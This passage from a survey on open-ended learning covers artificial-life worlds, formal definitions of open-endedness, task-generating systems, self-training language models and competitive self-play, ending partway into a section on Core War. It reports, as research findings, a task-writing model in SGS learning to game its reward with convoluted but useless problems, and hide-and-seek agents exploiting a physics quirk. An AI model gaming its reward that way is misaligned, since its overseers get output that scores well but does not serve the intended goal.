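Soros and Stanley tested the condition about new opportunities in Chromaria, a simulated world in which a creature can reproduce only after settling somewhere that matches its own colours. Settled creatures stay in place, so their bodies give later creatures new colours to match. In each of two worlds, they did five normal runs and five control runs in which creatures couldn't sense each other. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. The creatures' positions varied about 3.4 times as much in the normal runs as in the controls in one world, and 2.5 times as much in the other. New colour groups also kept appearing in the normal runs. This is good evidence that the condition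 matters in Chromaria, but it doesn't test the other three conditions, and new groups might have stopped appearing later.

### New variants and new kinds of thing

A longer neck and the first wing seem new in different ways. Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish them by how much of our description of the system has to change. The description consists of a model, which lists the kinds of thing in the system, and a meta-model, which contains the concepts used to write such lists. A novelty can fit the existing model, change the model, or change the meta-model. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) adopts these three types under different names and illustrates them with simulated creatures.

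| Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Exploratory | Neither layer | Limbs of a new length |
| Innovation | Expansive | The model | Walking, where creatures had only slithered |
| Emergence | Transformational | The meta-model | Flight, where creatures had only moved on land |

Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it keeps producing innovation or emergence. Taylor also counts endless variation, because a finite space of possibilities can be too large to explore within the lifetime of the universe. If we model Go by its rules, every new strategy is a variation, so Go could be open-ended by Taylor's definition but not by Banzhaf and colleagues'.

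Taylor also disagrees with Banzhaf and colleagues about whether repeats count. For Banzhaf and colleagues, a concept is new only the first time it appears, so the second animal to evolve flight would not count as emergence. Taylor compares every novelty with the original description, because each one opens up further possibilities.

Taylor's analysis suggests that the usual ingredients of Darwinian evolution explain only exploratory novelty. The other two types depend more on the building blocks of organisms and the laws of their environment, such as whether parts can combine into wholes that do more than the parts could separately.

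New levels of organisation, such as cells joining into animals, use up material quickly. If each unit combines ten units from the level below, one unit at the sixth level contains a million basic units. A simulation with only a million basic units would have room for one, so there would be no variants for selection to act on. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore conjecture that no finite system made of discrete parts can be open-ended in theory. Such a system can still be "effectively" open-ended as long as it has room for more. They think the biosphere and human technology meet this weaker standard for innovation, but leave open whether those systems meet it for emergence.

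### A definition built around an observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as organisms, research papers or versions of a game program. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model X̂ₜ to predict later ones. The prediction loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly this model predicts a later artifact X_T. The observer chooses in advance which features count towards the loss, so a student predicting a laboratory's papers can ignore their fonts. E[…] denotes the average over random outcomes.

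The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, if the observer stopped learning now, something harder to predict would always be on its way.

The system is learnable if, for every T and every t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that having seen more of the past always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions. With invented losses, it might look like this:

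| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on the 5th | Loss on the 6th | Loss on the 7th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Losses rise along each row because of novelty and fall down each column because of learnability.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because its frames, though unpredictable, don't become harder to predict over time. Once an observer has learned that every pixel is equally likely to be black or white, there is nothing more to learn.

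Now suppose a remote control keeps switching the television to random channels, each with its own arbitrary pattern of noise. Every switch may bring a surprise, but seeing the earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one, so the system is not learnable.

The learnability condition is so strict that a single lapse of memory can break it. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder than before. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version in which extra experience only rarely makes predictions worse.

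The novelty condition, however, is quite weak. It requires the loss to keep rising, but not by any minimum amount, so losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would satisfy it without ever reaching 2. The definition is also based on prediction rather than success at a task, so an agent could keep learning things from an open-ended system that hardly improve its results.

### AlphaGo, a mouse and an alien

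AlphaGo illustrates how much a system's open-endedness depends on the observer. Its artifacts are the successive versions of the program. These are novel to professional Go players because they win in ways the players did not foresee. They are also learnable, because people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it, though later versions can still beat them.

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is open-ended for the professional, but not for an average player or an oracle that knows perfect play. The average player finds its play surprising earlier in training, but eventually can't learn anything from such an unusual style. The oracle tries to predict how often each version will win against it, and finds no version novel.

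Hughes and colleagues also imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never understand the principles behind them. An engineering student finds them both new and understandable. A superintelligent alien understands them easily but may already know everything they contain.

So a system can be open-ended for a weak observer and closed for a stronger one. Even if people keep learning from a system, a more capable agent may have nothing left to learn from it. Conversely, a machine with a larger memory may go on learning after people have lost track, just as the student learns from designs that baffle the mouse.

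Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for every τ. Any test covers a limited time, so observation alone can support only the finite version.

### Why a closed system must repeat itself

Some systems can't be infinitely open-ended for anyone with a good enough memory. A machine whose entire state is n bits, and whose next state depends only on its present one, has 2ⁿ possible states. It must therefore return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, or eight steps if it has three bits. From then on it repeats the same loop forever, and someone who remembers the whole loop can predict everything that follows.

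The limit on how long a finite machine can run without repeating itself is usually remote in practice. At a billion steps a second, a machine with 64 bits of state could run for up to about 585 years before repeating, and one with 100 bits for nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Most systems repeat long before they reach this limit.

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) use this limit to define open-ended evolution in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They study an "organism", a cellular automaton w cells wide that follows one of the 256 possible eight-bit rules. An isolated organism that keeps the same rule must repeat within 2ʷ steps. Its evolution is unbounded if either its states or its rules take longer than that to repeat, and innovative if no single fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of states. To count as open-ended,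 it must be both.

An isolated organism can't pass, because passing means lasting longer than any isolated organism could. Something outside the organism has to keep changing its rule. Adams and colleagues tried three arrangements, using another row of cells as the environment. In the first, the new rule depended on the organism's own state and rule as well as the environment's state. In the second, it depended only on the environment. In the third, random noise flipped parts of the rule. The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that passed.

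| Organism's width in cells | Own state and equal-sized environment | Own state and environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment alone | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that only the arrangement involving the organism's own state scales up, because it keeps working in larger organisms and works better with larger environments. The trend is suggestive, but the evidence comes from organisms of seven cells or fewer.

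"Unbounded" also overstates the result. A four-cell organism qualifies if it goes more than 16 steps without repeating. Together with its rule and a ten-cell environment, it has 2⁴ × 2⁸ × 2¹⁰, or about 4.2 million, possible configurations, so the combined system must eventually repeat as well. Outside influence can help a small system avoid repeating itself for much longer than it could alone, but the novelty is still limited if the environment is also finite and follows fixed rules.

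### Can a predictable system keep growing more complex?

A system with unlimited memory needn't repeat itself. A program that counts upward from 1 produces infinitely many different states, but hardly anyone would call it creative. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil therefore set a higher standard in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016). Their standard, strong open-ended evolution, requires a system's complexity to keep growing without ever falling back much. They use measures of complexity under which random strings count as simple, because a random string contains no structure beyond its own digits.

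They call a system adapted when a short program could reconstruct its environment from its present state. Their main theorem is that if the adapted states of a system show strong open-ended evolution, no program can work out all the times at which those states appear, or even list infinitely many of those times.

To see why, suppose that a program could list these times. We could then describe the millionth adapted state by giving that program, the rules of the system and the number one million. The program and the rules stay the same length however long the system runs, so only the position in the list grows. Most large numbers have no pattern in their digits, so they add almost nothing to these measures of complexity. The complexity would therefore stay at almost the same level at infinitely many points in the list, so it couldn't keep growing without large falls.

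Unpredictability is necessary here but not sufficient, because a system can be impossible to predict without becoming more complex. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues adapt their example of strong open-ended evolution from Gregory Chaitin's work. The system searches for programs that produce ever larger busy beaver numbers, but nobody could build it, because running it would mean solving the halting problem. The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible states, which no physical computer has.

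The result is consistent with the learnability condition of Hughes and colleagues, because an observer can keep making better predictions without ever having a complete method. For example, mathematicians have found successive busy beaver values, even though no program can compute them all.

### Should anyone try to measure it?

After three decades of work, researchers still have no standard measure of open-endedness. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes the lack of agreement and favours a scale from definitely not open-ended to very strongly open-ended.

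Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argued in 2023 that researchers should focus on the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of just trying to measure it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) builds on this argument, adding that calling a system open-ended doesn't explain how it became so. A related worry is that if open-endedness depends on the observer, nobody can say objectively whether any system is open-ended.

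Hughes and colleagues reply that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective question once we specify the observer. We can then prove theorems about it or run experiments, such as testing how well people predict the system's next artifact. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions came close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data. But no computer can carry out this method exactly, so we can't use it to settle practical disputes.

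The reply shows that measurement is possible, but a good score may mean little, since Maley's parasites earned one by matching fixed strings of bits. Stepney and Hickinbotham are therefore right that a measure can't replace an explanation, but it is usually needed to test one. Soros and Stanley, for example, could measure the effect of hiding Chromaria's creatures from each other only because they had a way to compare the variety of behaviour in the two sets of runs.

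## Have artificial worlds kept producing new challenges?

Chromaria's runs were short for a process meant to continue indefinitely. Other researchers have run their worlds longer or filled them with richer tasks. Most of these systems eventually slowed or stalled, though not all for the same reason.

### Programs that evolve: Tierra, Avida and Geb

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a system of programs that copied themselves within part of a computer's memory. He wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. Copying errors produced variants, which competed for memory and processor time. Whenever memory filled up, a "reaper" deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Nobody scored the programs, so they only had to copy themselves before they were deleted.

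A program in Tierra finds its next piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, even if the match lies inside another program. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others took over the parasites' processor time. For a while, then, the programs set each other new problems. But shorter programs copy themselves faster, and Tierra rewarded only copying. Long runs tended to settle into small gains in efficiency, with one self-copier needing 22 instructions.

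Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, gives programs other work to do. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, programs earned extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations, with harder operations earning more. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It evolved in none of 50 when no other operation was rewarded, so the easier operations were necessary steps towards it. But people chose the nine operations, and a program that can perform them all can improve only its efficiency.

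Alastair Channon's Geb has no list of tasks. Its creatures live on a grid, where their neural networks control when they move, turn, fight and reproduce, so most of the challenge comes from other creatures. In 2001 Channon reported that Geb passed Bedau and colleagues' activity test, and it later passed a stricter version. Maley's parasites had shown that a pass may mean little, but Channon's 2019 experiment was more informative. He measured the complexity of Geb's most complex creatures while enlarging the world, the maximum size of their neural networks, or both. Complexity levelled off when he enlarged only one, but kept growing as far as he tested when he enlarged both. It grew only logarithmically with population, so each doubling of the population added about the same amount of complexity.

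### Breeding obstacle courses

POET, a 2019 system from Uber's AI laboratory, pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. It repeatedly alters the courses, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each walker practises on its own course, but POET occasionally tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better.

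These transfers helped walkers out of bad habits. One walker learned to shuffle across flat ground on one knee. Its descendant had to stand up to get over stumps, and when POET moved that descendant back to flat ground, it walked better than the original. POET's walkers also solved some courses that were too hard for walkers trained on them directly from the start.

Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a person watching it, but expect it to level off once its walkers can handle every terrain that its settings can describe. Enhanced POET (2020) replaced the short list of obstacle settings with small neural networks that can draw terrain of almost any shape. With the original settings, the number of new courses the system had both created and solved grew more slowly as a long run went on, but with the new terrain it kept rising until the run ended. This is good evidence that the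 original terrain had limited the walkers' progress. Even so, the basic task in every Enhanced POET course is still to walk to the far end.

### Billions of tasks, and tasks written as code

DeepMind's XLand is a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which agents find, move and combine objects. The agent AdA trained in the second version, XLand2, which has 25 billion task variants. The training program favoured the variants from which AdA could learn most at its current level. AdA gradually learned to solve unfamiliar tasks on the first try or within a few, but its progress levelled off after about a month.

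Larger neural networks and more tasks each let AdA handle a wider range of situations, which supports Hughes and colleagues' view that both the learner and the world limited it. They think that with ten times as much computation, AdA would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended. The count of 25 billion variants is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because the variants recombine a limited set of layouts and rules. An agent that has mastered the common skills may find most of the remaining tasks easy, as with long multiplications.

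OMNI-EPIC (2024) uses a language model to propose a task in words, then write the code for a simulated world and a test of success. Another model compares the proposal with earlier tasks and rejects it if it seems uninteresting. The system archives successes and failures to guide later proposals. In principle, it can produce any task that someone could program. In its longest demonstration, however, the researchers skipped the agents' training and treated every task as learned. The run therefore showed that the system could keep producing varied tasks, but not that an agent could keep learning from them.

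Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds without writing code for them. Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or agent can explore for a few minutes. In November 2025 the company announced SIMA 2, an agent that can practise in such worlds. A Gemini language model suggests tasks and scores the attempts, and the resulting experience helps train the next version of the agent. Because the scores come from a model's judgement instead of a fixed rule, scoring mistakes can become part of the training.

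Generated worlds may also have a limit. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on fixed data can't stay novel forever to an observer who has learned to predict that data. They still see video models like Genie as a promising source of tasks, because such models could cover far more situations than XLand does.

### Language models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model set itself programming exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives 7. The model may then have to predict the 7, find an input that gives 7, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. The computer checks every answer.

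The model earns one reward for solving a task and another for setting a good one. The reward for setting a task is 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts in which the model solves it, but zero if the model never solves it. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on tests of programming and mathematics. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. Since all three used the same method, the early plateau probably came from the model itself.

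*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to mathematics without a computer to check the answers. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the Solver's answers agree. The method discards questions on which fewer than three or more than seven of the ten answers agree.

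| Round | Solver's maths score | Training answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. As the questions got harder, the Solver's majority vote was wrong more often, so it was increasingly learning from its own mistakes. (These percentages rely on Google's Gemini model as the judge. In a separate check, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 63% of the third round's answers as right.)

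Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, though. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 71% of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model in the table kept improving until only 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes its answers less varied.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds. In every case accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. With R-Zero and a strict scoring rule, accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Given eight attempts at each problem, the model solved 75.4% of problems at the peak but only 55.6% at the end. By the end it also found about half as many different correct solutions per problem, so it had lost methods it could use before.

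To find out when the training stopped producing new material, the researchers trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. For R-Zero, this difference fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Ending the training once the difference had stayed low for two rounds raised the average accuracy of the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%. The measure detects repetition, but it doesn't show whether new text is useful, since novel nonsense would also be hard to predict.

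Not every self-training system has peaked so early. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes a model that sets itself problems about images. Its average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. But five rounds is only one more than R-Zero took to peak in the longer experiment.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks how an agent could keep improving in a closed system, which here means one that receives no information from outside. An observer outside the system decides what counts as improvement but can't pass that judgement in. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability the observer wants if three conditions hold:

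- Feedback inside the system must be informative and must keep matching what the observer wants.
- The agent's experience must cover a broad enough range of situations.
- The agent must have enough memory and computing power.

Schaul sees the third condition as a practical limit that may fade as computers improve. The first two would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power, because it could still pursue the wrong score or never encounter the situations where it needs to improve.

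His example is a closed system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The agent writes proofs, a program checks them, and the agent adds useful intermediate results to a growing collection. The checker makes the feedback reliable, so the main difficulty is coverage, meaning whether the agent thinks of the right intermediate results. The 2026 proof didn't test this scenario because the Claude models involved had learned from human writing.

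The conditions explain several of the stalls. Tierra's feedback favoured fast copying, but its observers hoped for complexity. POET's original courses and XLand2 lacked coverage, and AdA's network also lacked capacity. R-Zero's feedback got worse as its questions got harder. Absolute Zero gets reliable feedback from running programs, but it practises only on programs that always give the same output for the same input. Self-play in Go left a gap in coverage even though the rules give perfect feedback about who won. KataGo became superhuman without learning to defend its large rings of stones.

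Coverage is also hard to maintain in conversation. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), language models that talk to themselves for many turns drift towards similar states whatever topic they started with. Schaul's remedy is to have agents play many narrow "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. This makes each scoring rule easier to design, but the system still needs a way to judge which games are worth playing.

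### Does outside material keep the improvement going?

A direct test is to run the same method with and without outside material, as *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) did. In the version with documents, the Challenger read passages from 20,000 documents and wrote questions whose answers were in the text. The Solver had to answer without seeing the passage. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.8% before training, 43.9% after training with documents, and 40.7% after training without them. The closed version therefore achieved about 60% of the improvement achieved with documents.

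Documents supply both new subjects and reliable answers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of feedback. Liu and colleagues call the collection "near-inexhaustible", but they drew only about 82,000 passages from it for training, around four for each document. A much longer run would show whether the model exhausts that collection too.

Small amounts of human material also help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) took human-written questions from a collection of 232,000, mixed them into R-Zero's training, and sometimes showed them to the Challenger as examples. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

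| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero alone | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero with 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Zero with 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |

The human questions delayed the plateau. Wang and colleagues had a similar result when they added outside problems after self-training had stopped producing gains. They chose problems that resembled the model's failures but differed from what it had already practised, and its average maths score rose by another 2.1 points.

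The clearest sign that a model has run short of material is that it resumes learning when given more. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports this pattern in a model that answers questions about satellite images. On a fixed dataset, the model's accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, though the gains shrank. In a separate test that repeatedly doubled the data, the model kept improving. The extra questions came from the same collection, so the model needed more examples but not necessarily a new kind of task.

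Access to outside information does not guarantee lasting progress. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions with a search engine, which gives them far more material than models of their size could absorb. Their performance still peaked within about 50 training steps. A second round improved the two model sizes by a further 4.9% and 1.6%, and after that the results varied with size.

### Finding out which part has stalled

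A score can stay flat because of the world, the learner, the task generator or the computing budget. Changing one while keeping the others the same helps separate these causes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Because Lean checks every proof, wrong answers can't enter the training as they do in R-Zero.

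The SGS system uses three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model as a Solver, a Conjecturer and a Guide. For each statement that the Solver can't yet prove, the Conjecturer writes a related but easier one. The Guide scores the new statement for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a score for difficulty, so it gets little reward for a hard statement that is irrelevant or unclear.

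| Change to the system | Effect on proofs found | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the Guide | Estimated limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5% | New problems became long and convoluted |
| Stop training the Conjecturer | Worse than without the Guide, but better than no self-set problems | The Solver soon mastered the problems on offer |
| Remove the Guide and hide the unsolved statements from the Conjecturer | No better than no self-set problems | New problems were hard but didn't help |
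| Train the Solver with another common method | No better than that method without self-set problems | The Solver nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed |

The first three changes affected only the task generator. Without the Guide, over 80% of the new statements ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original ones. The Conjecturer had learned to produce problems that were of the right difficulty but not useful. The Solver had more to train on than in the full system, yet proved fewer of the original statements.

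The last change shows how a learner can stop a task generator from working. When the Solver's attempts at a problem become nearly alike, they tend to all succeed or all fail. The Conjecturer earns nothing for problems that the Solver always or never solves, so it no longer gets guidance about what to write. This might look like a shortage of good problems, even though the cause is the similarity of the Solver's attempts.

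In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) left the task-writing model untrained and selected the tasks that suited the current solver. Their method did about as well as R-Zero in less than half the time. When they replaced the task-writing model with an outside one, the solver improved further, so the same solver could still learn from better tasks.

In other cases the training method is the problem. *SE-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can absorb new knowledge and later use it without looking it up. Absolute Zero's method failed completely. But a model trained to imitate worked answers to its own exercises scored 22.5%, compared with 39.6% for one trained on carefully chosen exercises, so the self-made exercises contained something to learn, though less than the chosen ones.

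A bad filter can ruin training even if the generator and the learner both work. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares the effects of how a model is rewarded and how its self-set tasks are filtered before it trains on them. Strict filtering kept training stable under every reward tested, even one that only measured whether the solver's answers were consistent with each other. Without the filter, no reward prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for consistency, giving the task-setter access to the right answers made the collapse faster. The solver then got clear tasks on which it could quickly settle into consistent wrong answers.

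More computing power helps only if the rest of the system can use it. Running R-Zero for 15 rounds lowered its score, while SGS kept finding new proofs over 200 rounds. SGS eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary training without self-set problems never solved. It also overtook a model nearly 100 times its size that had four attempts at each statement.

SGS may have a limit too. Bailey and colleagues expect it to stop improving once it has proved 67.1% of the statements. But they got this figure by fitting an S-shaped curve, which always has an upper limit, so the fit can't show whether the limit is real. They also expect that harder problems will need a Guide that learns, which theirs doesn't. The experiments with self-training language models in this section mostly used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Larger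 models began to decline later in R-Zero and gained more from Absolute Zero, but neither experiment shows whether a large enough model could avoid a plateau altogether.

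## Do competing agents keep setting each other harder problems?

Most systems that invented their own tasks eventually stalled. But in Geb, where most of the challenge came from other creatures, complexity kept growing as far as Channon tested it. An adapting rival seems a promising source of new problems, because each side's task gets harder whenever the other improves.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen made this idea famous in 1973. He used fossils to work out how long 25,000 groups of organisms lasted, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He found that a group's chance of dying out did not depend on its age, as UChicago Medicine's *Evolutionary theorist Leigh Van Valen, PhD, 1935-2010* explains. A group that had survived for 50 million years was no safer than a young one, even though we might expect it to be unusually well adapted.

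*Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) traces Van Valen's explanation to the ties between species. When one species improves, life gets harder for its competitors, prey and parasites, so each must keep adapting to hold its place. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. The fossils fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because extinction would also be unrelated to age if volcanoes and changes in climate killed off groups at random.

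### Relative and absolute progress

Suppose foxes and rabbits both run 10% faster than their ancestors. The foxes still catch the same share of rabbits, so neither species has made relative progress, though both have made absolute progress in speed. A fox as slow as its ancestors would starve, so each animal can gain a lot from speed even though the two species together gain nothing. To measure absolute progress, we need to compare the competitors with something that doesn't improve along with them.

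Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, had such a yardstick. He tried to design short sorting networks. A sorting network puts numbers in order through a fixed series of steps, each comparing the numbers in two given positions and swapping them if they are the wrong way round. Three numbers need three steps: compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. For 16 numbers, nobody knew the minimum. In 1962 two researchers published a network with 65 steps and conjectured that it was the best possible, but by 1969 others had found one with 60.

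Hillis bred populations of 65,536 sorting networks for up to 5,000 generations. The half of each generation that sorted the most test inputs correctly produced the next generation. The best network he got this way had 65 steps. The populations tended to settle on a few imperfect designs, and most of the tests soon became too easy to distinguish between networks.

Then he let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 inputs and scored a point for every input its network failed to sort. Once many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it spread, so no imperfect design stayed common for long. The best network now had 61 steps.

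The parasites helped Hillis get closer to the ceiling but couldn't raise it. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s can sort anything, so there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases to check. Once a network passes them all, no parasite can score against it. Hillis's encoding also ruled out a new record, because it allowed no network shorter than 60 steps. He gave every network the 32 opening steps that most of the best designs share, so evolution only had to find the rest.

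Rivalry can also break down much earlier. If one side gets so strong that it wins every contest, its rivals all score zero, and selection can't favour the ones that came closest to winning. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) suggests remedying it in sorting networks by making the parasites less severe.

### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders scored +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. The agents learned to use the objects without being rewarded for touching them.

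| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Run away and chase |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | First lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
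| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Riding a box works only because a quirk in the simulation lets agents push themselves along while standing on a box they are holding. Baker and colleagues nevertheless consider the game bounded and doubt it would produce more than these six stages. They could be wrong again, but a few boxes and ramps probably allow only a limited number of useful tricks.

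The scores in such a game mostly show which team is ahead, so the researchers measured absolute progress on five separate tasks, such as building to a plan or returning to a starting point. Agents trained in hide-and-seek did slightly better than untrained agents and agents trained to explore on three of the tasks, but had no advantage on the other two. Hundreds of millions of games had improved their hide-and-seek much more than their ability to do other tasks.

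### Going round in circles

An agent can beat its latest opponent without getting better overall. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its previous version. If that version always plays rock, the next will play paper, the one after that scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but later versions are no better at the game than the first.

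StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build economies and armies in real time, also has strategies that counter one another. DeepMind therefore trained its program AlphaStar in a "League" of varied opponents. The main agents tried to beat everyone, while "exploiter" agents only looked for flaws in the others (DeepMind, 2019). An exploiter can be useful even if it plays poorly overall, like a friend who helps someone practise by repeating one awkward attack. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but its main agent later proved fragile against some unusual strategies, as KataGo did in Go.

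*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a spinning top as a general picture of how such cycles relate to skill. Height stands for overall strength, and width for the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, and narrow near perfect play because few strategies succeed at that level. In between, players of similar strength can have many styles, each good against some of the others.

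The middle can be extremely wide. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. To prove this, Czarnecki and colleagues imagine players who begin by filling their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a shared table, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of winners and losers, including a giant cycle. Half the board has 180 points, and a player can fill them in more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different orders. Even tic-tac-toe allows 47 players of this kind.

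Nobody who wanted to win would play like that, so we can conclude little about sensible players from the proof. The researchers also tested around 1,000 programs of varying strength in each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. The cycles were widest at middling skill and shrank towards the best play. In simulated training, learners with a small pool of opponents kept cycling, but those with a large enough pool almost always reached the strongest strategy. A varied pool therefore matters most when learners are at middling skill.

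Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their armies among several battlefields, does not have this shape. Its cycles get wider as players improve, because a strong player has to mix more plans to stay unpredictable. Czarnecki and colleagues regard the spinning top as typical of games people play for enjoyment, but some real conflicts may be more like Blotto.

### Why rivalry alone can't raise the ceiling

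Even a game full of cycles has a strategy that no rival can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the average result against an opponent who always plays rock is

⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

and the other two moves give the same answer. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds generally. In any finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy, possibly a random mixture, that guarantees a certain average result. If both use such strategies, neither can gain by switching, and game theorists call this an equilibrium. A cleverer rival can't do any better against it.

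Unlimited headroom therefore requires the set of possible strategies to grow. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors because they fall in, but loses to paper, which covers the opening. The random mixture of rock, paper and scissors, which nobody could exploit in the original game, now loses two-thirds of its games against someone who always plays the well and wins only a third.

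But the larger game also has an equilibrium: playing paper, scissors and the well a third of the time each. Rock has become useless because the well gets an equal or better result than rock against every move. A contest can keep offering gains forever only if new moves keep appearing and some are better than the old ones. In a large enough game, though, rivals may run out of computing power long before they reach the equilibrium.

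### Programs that fight for memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, seems to leave a lot of room for new strategies. Programs called "warriors" share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns carrying out one instruction each. Each tries to crash the others, for example by writing a fatal instruction into their path, and the last one running wins.

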